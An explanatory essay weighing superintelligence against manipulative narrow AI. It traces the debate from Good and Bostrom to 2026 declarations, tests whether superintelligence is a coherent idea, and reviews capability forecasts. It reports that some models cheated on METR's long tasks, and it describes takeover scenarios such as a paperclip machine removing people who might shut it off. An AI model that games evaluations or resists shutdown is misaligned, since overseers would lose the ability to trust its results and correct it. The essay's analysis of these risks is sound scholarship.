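# Is superintelligence or manipulative narrow AI the more pressing danger?

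## What are the two dangers, and how did they come to be set against each other?

Some AI researchers expect machines to become far more capable than people within years, and fear that people would then lose control of their own future. Others think this is speculation, and that the danger worth worrying about comes from much simpler systems that already shape what people see and believe. The two sides have argued since about 2014, though the evidence and the people involved have changed.

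### The terms

Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify because it beats every living player by a wide margin but only at chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring only that AI match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A narrow system is AI built or used for one kind of task, such as ranking posts or generating fake video. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, can do many tasks without being rebuilt.

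Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. A chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting with accurate figures about lung cancer persuades him without manipulating him. If it invents a test result to frighten him into quitting, it manipulates him, even if he is better off for it.

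An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition therefore includes a future in which people survive under machines they can never overrule.

Bostrom's best-known example of the danger from superintelligence is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible. As Robert Hart retells it in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the machine might turn everything into paper clips, including people. It would also have a reason to get rid of people early, because they might switch it off.

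The other danger could come from a video app's recommender system, the software that chooses which videos each user sees. If the app's owners set it to maximise viewing time, and frightening videos keep people watching, the software will show more of them. After a few years, millions of users could believe that their cities are far more dangerous than they are, without anyone intending this or the software understanding fear or cities.

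### From Good's essay to Bostrom's critics

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Good thought the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

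Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about that condition. He argued that a very capable machine, whatever its final goal, might seek resources, protect itself and improve its own abilities, and that the default outcome for humanity could be doom. The book became a best seller, and Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk issued similar warnings.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was among those who replied quickly, and he told everyone to relax. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that recent advances let machines sort inputs into classes, such as pictures with and without cats, but gave them no intentions and no understanding of what a cat is. A Roomba cannot tell a person from any other obstacle. A machine that meant people harm would need to understand the world, handle objects better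 than people do and understand people well enough to outwit them. Brooks expected this to take, "most likely, centuries". He also cited a review of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950, which found that experts had done no better than amateurs. That finding also weakens Brooks's own estimate, since it is another expert prediction.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, published an essay in 2016 called *Should we be afraid of AI?*, whose subtitle calls true AI "utterly implausible". His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to get smarter by talking to people on Twitter. It picked up their abusive language instead, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Floridi wanted people to drop the science fiction and focus on AI's actual challenges, though he also thought those who completely disbelieved in true AI were mistaken. His later paper *Ultraintelligent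 Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* called science-fiction scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible".

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought numbers. In 2016 he asked fellows of the field's main scholarly association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 responses:

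- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey but was still worried. Dafoe and Russell also pointed to Bostrom's preface, where he writes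 that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close.

The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. In 2016 almost nobody in the exchange expected superintelligence soon, and the two sides disagreed about whether a distant catastrophe deserves work now.

### The dispute since 2023

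The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 removed much of that shared sense of distance. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced models. The Center said the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. The sentence gives no probability or date and does not mention superintelligence.

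In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial arguing that doomsday talk about AI distracts from the harm AI does today. Critics of AI companies added that the people who had signed warnings about AI were the ones building it. That September, O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote for policymakers in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that the idea of superintelligence rests on "several questionable assumptions", mainly that more data and computing power will keep producing better systems. He argued that AI can cause trouble without superintelligence, since it has already made disinformation easier to produce.

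The next declaration was the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter, and the statement's page later showed 71,390 signatures. The signatories ranged from Hinton, Bengio and Russell to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

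The institute has given more than one definition of what it wants to prohibit. The statement's page describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most". The difference matters because a system could be better than everyone at most cognitive tasks and still be very bad at some that matter for taking control of anything.

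Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, according to an essay in Prospect. Others left with warnings in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September and wrote that the industry was racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon complained that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 percent, though he called the risk from existing models low. Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence.

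On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, posted that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that models no longer lack the intelligence to surpass people in every field, only the know-how particular to each field, "plumbing and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reads the post as a reaction to a mathematician at Anthropic, who had said that he and the company's chatbot Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Nobody had verified the proof at that point. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा* reports that Vie McCoy, who left OpenAI in early December, does not think extinction is the most likely outcome, but fears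 that people will live under the rule of machines with no say in their future, rather like animals in a zoo.

People disagree about how much weight this testimony deserves. Company insiders see systems before the public does, but a resignation letter does not measure risk. According to the essay in Prospect, journalists had hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. The linguist Emily Bender complained there that the news treats industry insiders as the experts and everyone else as "sceptics". Others denied the premise, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who replied to the November alarm that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and said the danger was the people who control the technology.

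### What each side has to show

Critics who say people should stop worrying about superintelligence have made four different claims, which cannot all be true.

One objection is that the idea of superintelligence is incoherent. The essay in Prospect comes close to this when it calls AGI "scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence, because the people who define it leave out empathy and keep whatever is measurable and commercially useful. If there is no such thing as general human ability, no machine can greatly exceed it. Because this objection is about concepts, better test scores cannot settle it. Floridi's claim that superintelligence is "implausible" is weaker, since an idea has to make sense before anyone can judge it implausible.

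Brooks and Etzioni held that superintelligence is coherent but far off. Of the four claims, this is the one that events could most easily disprove. None of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in 2026, within months of Wang's post. This doesn't show that Wang is right, but an estimate of centuries and an estimate of months cannot both be good.

Some people also think superintelligence is near but not dangerous, and those who expect it to cure diseases and end scarcity often talk this way. Their usual premise is that a machine will have no urge to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in, a claim the computer scientist Yann LeCun has defended. Whether that is true depends on how goals arise in AI systems and on whether people can correct them, so evidence about timing does not bear on it.

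Last, someone can accept that the danger is real but give it a lower priority. The *Nature* editorial is close to this position. So is Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy whom *Prospect* quotes as warning against regulation built "around a future fantasy", though the word "fantasy" suggests that he is not very convinced of the danger. This is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources from harms that AI causes today. It is about politics and budgets, so it could be true even if Bostrom is right about everything else.

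Writers often make these claims in the same paragraph, and a writer who can no longer defend one can switch to another without saying so. Defenders of the superintelligence worry have a similar habit of arguing that superintelligence would be dangerous without showing that it is close. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive, but whether the danger is pressing does.

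Those who think manipulative AI is the more pressing danger also have to show several things. They must show that such systems exist, that they work, that they do great harm, and that this harm is more urgent than the danger from superintelligence. The first is the easiest to show. O'Shaughnessy says that AI makes disinformation easier to generate, but that doesn't show that anyone believes it. Common Dreams lists "manipulation of opinion and behavior" among the things that current systems can do, but gives no case in which one did it. Even proof that a system changes minds would not establish how much harm it does, because a small shift in opinion may fade within days or may decide a close election. Showing that manipulation is more urgent would also require comparing it with superintelligence.

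### What "narrow" means

The meaning of "narrow" has changed during the debate. When Brooks called AI systems "very narrow tools", in a video that The Robot Report quoted, he meant that each could solve one sub-problem and nothing else. That was a fair description of the machines of the time, which could win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or at Go but do little more. Feed-ranking software and voice cloning are still narrow in this sense, but many of today's persuasive systems are narrow only in how they are used. Somebody who wants ten thousand political messages, each fitted to its reader, can ask the same general-purpose model that other customers use to write code or summarise contracts.

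A program that ranks videos will not turn into a superintelligence, however well it ranks them. But a general-purpose model is the kind of system Wang expects to surpass people in every field, so for such a model the comparison between superintelligence and narrow AI may be between two stages, or two uses, of one technology.

In its press release, the Future of Life Institute recommends narrow AI as the alternative to superintelligence, in the form of "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in health, energy and education. The signatories include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who is also among the best-known advocates of the view that AI can manipulate people without being generally intelligent. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who also signed, said he wanted specific tools that cure diseases, not AI that would "groom our kids" or "turn us all into slop junkies", which he thought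 was what the big companies mean when they talk about building superintelligence.

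## Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparing minds, and some critics think the comparison makes no sense. If they are right, there is no need to ask when such a machine will arrive or what it would do, and manipulative AI is the more pressing danger by default.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has been a sceptic since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", but stood by his claim that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. In his own open letter, Alexander answered Pinker's arguments in order and accused him of writing dishonourably about the subject. Pinker returned to the quarrel in November with *Will We All Go Together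 When We Go?* (2026), noting that Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

Pinker's first argument is about the concept of superintelligence itself. He thinks people who fear it treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and ends in "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. These are separate objections, and the first has the longer history.

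### Many abilities or one quantity?

People in the AI industry often talk as if intelligence were a measurable quantity. In the post quoted by Common Dreams, Wang warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that Altman's claim requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, that Aschenbrenner's comparison requires a single scale running from preschool to high school, and that nobody has shown that either exists. IQ scores do not supply one, because they record a person's place among other people. Someone with an IQ of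 150 is therefore not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. The philosopher Tim Crane makes a similar objection in an interview with Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and surroundings. He asked whether a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive for more than a few days. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

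The theorem is correct, but most possible problems have no pattern, like guessing the next number in a random list. People who talk about intelligence don't mean skill at those problems, and Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes them. Chollet still thought intelligence could be measured, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes defining it by how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

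That still leaves the question of how to compare two systems that are good at different things. Suppose an examiner marks systems A and B out of 100 on each of four tasks, and engineers then retrain B.

| Task | A | B | B after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating contracts | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Proving theorems | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Diagnosing illness | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Planning a journey | 70 | 65 | 80 |

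Before the retraining, A beats B at all four tasks, so A has the higher average however the tasks are weighted. For these tasks, then, "A is more intelligent than B" is true even if people disagree about which of them matter. An examiner who didn't have the marks, and knew only which system did better at each task, would reach the same verdict.

After the retraining, each system scores higher on two tasks. If all four tasks count equally, A averages 75 and B 72.5. If diagnosis and planning count for 30 percent each and the other two for 20 percent each, A gets 73 and B gets 75. The systems are the same in both calculations, so we can't say which is more intelligent until somebody chooses the weights.

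Bostrom's definition is close to the first case. A machine could be better than people at nearly everything even if "1,000 times smarter" means nothing. "Greatly exceeds" needs some measure of how much better the machine is, but each domain can have its own, such as games won in chess or mistakes per thousand diagnoses.

The looser part of the definition is "virtually all". Suppose a machine beats people by 20 marks at 98 tasks out of 100 and loses by 20 at the other two. People have the higher weighted average only if those two tasks carry more than half of the total weight. That weighting would be strange for most purposes, but it might be right if keeping control depended on those two tasks. Bostrom's definition also doesn't list the domains, so someone could change the count by treating each chess opening as a separate domain.

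Alexander makes the same point with a joke paper from 2017 by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine can be bigger than a person, because size has several dimensions and a snake, for example, is longer than a person but also thinner. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. The example is a good reply to anyone who says that things can never be compared on a quality with several dimensions, but it does not show that any existing AI surpasses people in every way. GPT-6, OpenAI's model of 2026, may well be better than GPT-2 in every way, as Alexander says, but he accepts that today's models are still better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects further improvement to make them better than people even at their weakest tasks. That forecast could be wrong without making the concept of superintelligence incoherent.

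### Do abilities rise together?

Alexander also thinks intelligence is closer to a single quantity than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker himself has written about this finding in people, and Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he relies on Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who he says found that one factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering.

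This is good evidence that models improve at many things at once, but weaker evidence that they have one underlying ability. Companies build each generation with more data and computing power, and that alone could make scores on unrelated tests rise together. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together, because both increase with age. The 80 percent also describes how models differ from one another, so it doesn't let us rank people and models on a single scale. A model can be far ahead of most people at translation and behind a child at something else. The reason scores rise together hardly matters for Bostrom's definition, though, because if they all keep rising, the machine ends up better than people at nearly everything.

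In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalled a long email exchange in which Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One blunder, according to Alexander, was that early models could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander predicted that bigger models would overcome such failures, and they did. He says that Pinker doubted this, and that in 2023 Pinker again doubted that the models would improve exponentially.

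According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admitted in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. A bad forecast does not refute his view of what intelligence is. But Alexander used the idea of general improvement to predict what later models would do, and the prediction came true. That is a reason to think the idea is useful even if nobody can define it exactly.

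### A formula for intelligence

Some computer scientists have tried to define it exactly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), boiled them down to one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. At each step the agent does something and receives an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter then defined the agent's intelligence as

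Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. It is a measure of how complicated the environment is.
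- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. If the shortest program has 10 bits, the weight is 1/1,024. If it has 20 bits, the weight is about a thousand times smaller.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The score is the sum of the agent's expected success in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent that can do only one thing scores poorly even if it does that thing perfectly, because it fails almost everywhere else.

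Nobody can calculate this score exactly. To find K(μ), you must rule out every shorter program, but some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score in 2011 by testing agents on a random sample of programs instead of all of them.

The other difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very short program and so carries a lot of weight. Legg and Hutter call the computer that fixes the language the "reference machine". You can switch from one machine to another by adding a translator, so the lengths never differ by more than the length of the translator. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a 100-bit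 translator can change the weight by a factor of about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible.

Choosing a reference machine is therefore like choosing the weights in the table. An agent that beats another in every environment scores higher on every reference machine, but if each wins in some environments, the choice of machine may decide which scores higher. Legg and Hutter answered the claim that no single scale of intelligence is possible by writing one down, but they did not find one that everyone has to accept.

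### What a mind can find out

Pinker's second objection was that a mind can know only what it can observe and test. This is true, even of AIXI, Hutter's name for the agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. AIXI starts out without knowing which environment it is in. It has to find out by acting and watching what happens, and it makes mistakes along the way. Perfect intelligence in this sense is far from omniscience, and Bostrom's definition requires neither.

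People also learn only by observation and experiment, so this limit does not by itself favour them. Pinker's point would rule out superintelligence only if people were close to the best that any mind could do with the same evidence, and it is hard to see why they would be. In mathematics and board games, a machine can also produce its own evidence. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human Go player by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

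The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out that AI's progress varies by field. AI has done best in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Curing cancer is harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients.

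The column's historical example is the race to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft crashed. The Wrights succeeded because they kept testing and correcting. The example does show that a clever design still needs trials, but the Wrights were also very good at choosing trials. They tested some 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel they had built, which taught them more than building 200 gliders could have. A more intelligent researcher still needs experiments, but may need fewer.

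In his book, Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do but much faster. This is perhaps the simplest reply to the charge that superintelligence is incoherent, since it requires no new scale and no ability that people lack. A machine that thought like a good biologist but ten thousand times faster could read a year's worth of papers in under an hour. But it would still have to wait a week to see how a cell culture grows over a week.

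### Comparing machines with people who have tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy slowly, object to the comparison for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that people have always added to their abilities with tools, so an AI system should be compared with a person who also has AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using it. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and tools have increased people's power.

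Chollet had similarly argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and institutions. A columnist in ITWeb asks whether machine intelligence belongs to the model or to the whole system of data centres, training data and people correcting errors that makes the model's performance possible.

This is a fair criticism of many headlines. A model that beats an unaided lawyer in an exam has not beaten a law firm, and certainly not a law firm that uses the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw two testable predictions from their view. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the second prediction is right, a manipulative AI would have little advantage over a skilled human manipulator.

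As an argument against the concept, however, the comparison is too easy for people to win. Someone who copies every answer from an AI system does as well as the system, so an AI can hardly ever beat a person who has access to it and knows when to copy, even if that person contributes nothing. In chess, human partners have come to contribute less. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at working with the machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse, so human partners now get credit for team results they have very little to do with.

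The comparison also assumes that the AI is willing to help. People who worry about loss of control have in mind a system that acts against human wishes, so humans would have to rely on other tools they can trust, including weaker AI systems. Whether those tools would be enough is an open question, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can oversee AI without approving its every decision is more relevant to it than the definition of intelligence is. But a machine that outperformed people and their trustworthy tools in nearly every domain is no harder to imagine than one that outperformed people alone.

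### From the idea to the machine

A machine that is much better than people at nearly everything remains a coherent idea despite these objections. The objections do show that "a thousand times smarter" has no agreed meaning, that no mind could be omniscient, and that a machine that wins at some tasks and loses at others is neither above nor below people until someone says what counts.

An idea can be coherent even if nobody can build it. Hutter defined AIXI exactly, but no computer could run it because it depends on the same program lengths that nobody can calculate. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is much less demanding, but we need evidence about AI progress, not the definition, to judge whether anyone can build one.

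Being better at thinking would also not be the same as having power. According to the Korea Times column, Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but also none with scientists alone.

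The 4 percent can also support a more worrying conclusion. A small group of physicists persuaded the American government that a bomb was possible, and the government supplied the factories, the money and more than 100,000 workers. A machine that could think but not build could likewise get these from others, so how much it could do would depend partly on whom it could persuade.

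## How close is superintelligence?

No AI system today meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and forecasters who look at much the same data disagree by decades about when one will. Some extrapolate from recent rapid progress. Others doubt that the progress will continue, or that the data measure the right thing.

### The length of task an AI can do

The best-known curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that pays skilled programmers to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. METR then gives an AI model each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the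 horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can do, measured by how long the tasks take a programmer. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In January, METR (2026) calculated that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. In March, it corrected a mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

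METR's estimates for the most capable models have since become unreliable. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the model's limit, but only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 hours to 66. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Models also cheat, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged at least 16 percent of the successful runs it reviewed on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated one class of runs.

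Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, has a more basic complaint, which is that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Metavert gives an 80 percent horizon of about 1.5 hours for the best public models in early 2026, when their 50 percent horizon was 12 hours. We can work out what this implies for stricter standards, because METR's curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 12 hours at 50 percent and 1.5 hours at 80 percent give a β of 2/3. On that curve, the model would succeed 99 times in 100 only at tasks that take a person less than 45 seconds.

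METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a curve fitted to longer tasks gives only a rough estimate. But Marcus is right that a 12-hour horizon means much less than it seems to. The 80 percent horizon has grown about as fast as the 50 percent one, so his point doesn't show that progress is slow.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR accepts part of this. It compares the people it times to new hires who don't know the project, and says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work.

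In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure the difference. OpenAI published figures in September and November 2026 on how often its models succeed at tasks its own staff give them, and Google released similar figures. Naam estimates that Google's models succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's at tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's curve are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

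Part of the gap was expected, because someone who knows a project can be up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR uses to time its tasks. A "two-hour" task might take that person 12 minutes. The rest of the gap suggests that real work has difficulties METR's tasks leave out. Still, even a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam replies that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

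This is probably the best evidence against a very early date, but if researchers give harder tasks to better models, the success rate on those tasks will understate how much the models have improved. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids that problem but is less realistic.

### When hard tests stop being hard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked which curves best predicted data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a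 problem in steps before answering.

The index has since risen by about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon, so the horizon would be doubling roughly every four months. The rule comes from models that METR could still measure, and nobody has shown that it holds for more capable ones.

In 2026, AI reached near-perfect scores on two tests that were designed to stay difficult. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like worlds whose rules the player has to discover, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. On FrontierMath Tier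 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch, which runs the test, declared the test used up.

A low score on a new test is therefore poor evidence that AI has reached a limit. But a computer can check the answers to both tests, so high scores are weak evidence of how well AI does work whose quality people disagree about.

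The most striking result is in mathematics. In August, Anthropic described a partial result by Claude that did not settle the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician whose claim preceded Wang's post, released a full proof he had developed with Claude. He published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two bodies that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day. The proof is about 17 million lines long. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work.

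Claude's share of the achievement is less clear. Alpöge pointed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, who doubted that any human was about to find such a proof. Nestor Guillen, another mathematician, thought the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool" and helped dispel the idea of a "machine god".

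The proof shows that AI can exceed the best people in one of the hardest human activities, at least with a mathematician steering it. To meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, AI would have to do this in virtually all domains. Wang thinks it will, and TheWrap quotes him as saying that coding is "nearly solved" and that nearly every field could advance faster than people can understand. He offered no measurement of his own for fields without such quick checks.

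### AI in AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, past trends may understate future progress. The companies' own figures suggest that it does. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. It also used its own models to rate how much of its AI research work Claude "leads" under human supervision, and reported that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in September that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days, though people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

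A more independent figure came on 5 November, when METR published an investigation of Anthropic. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

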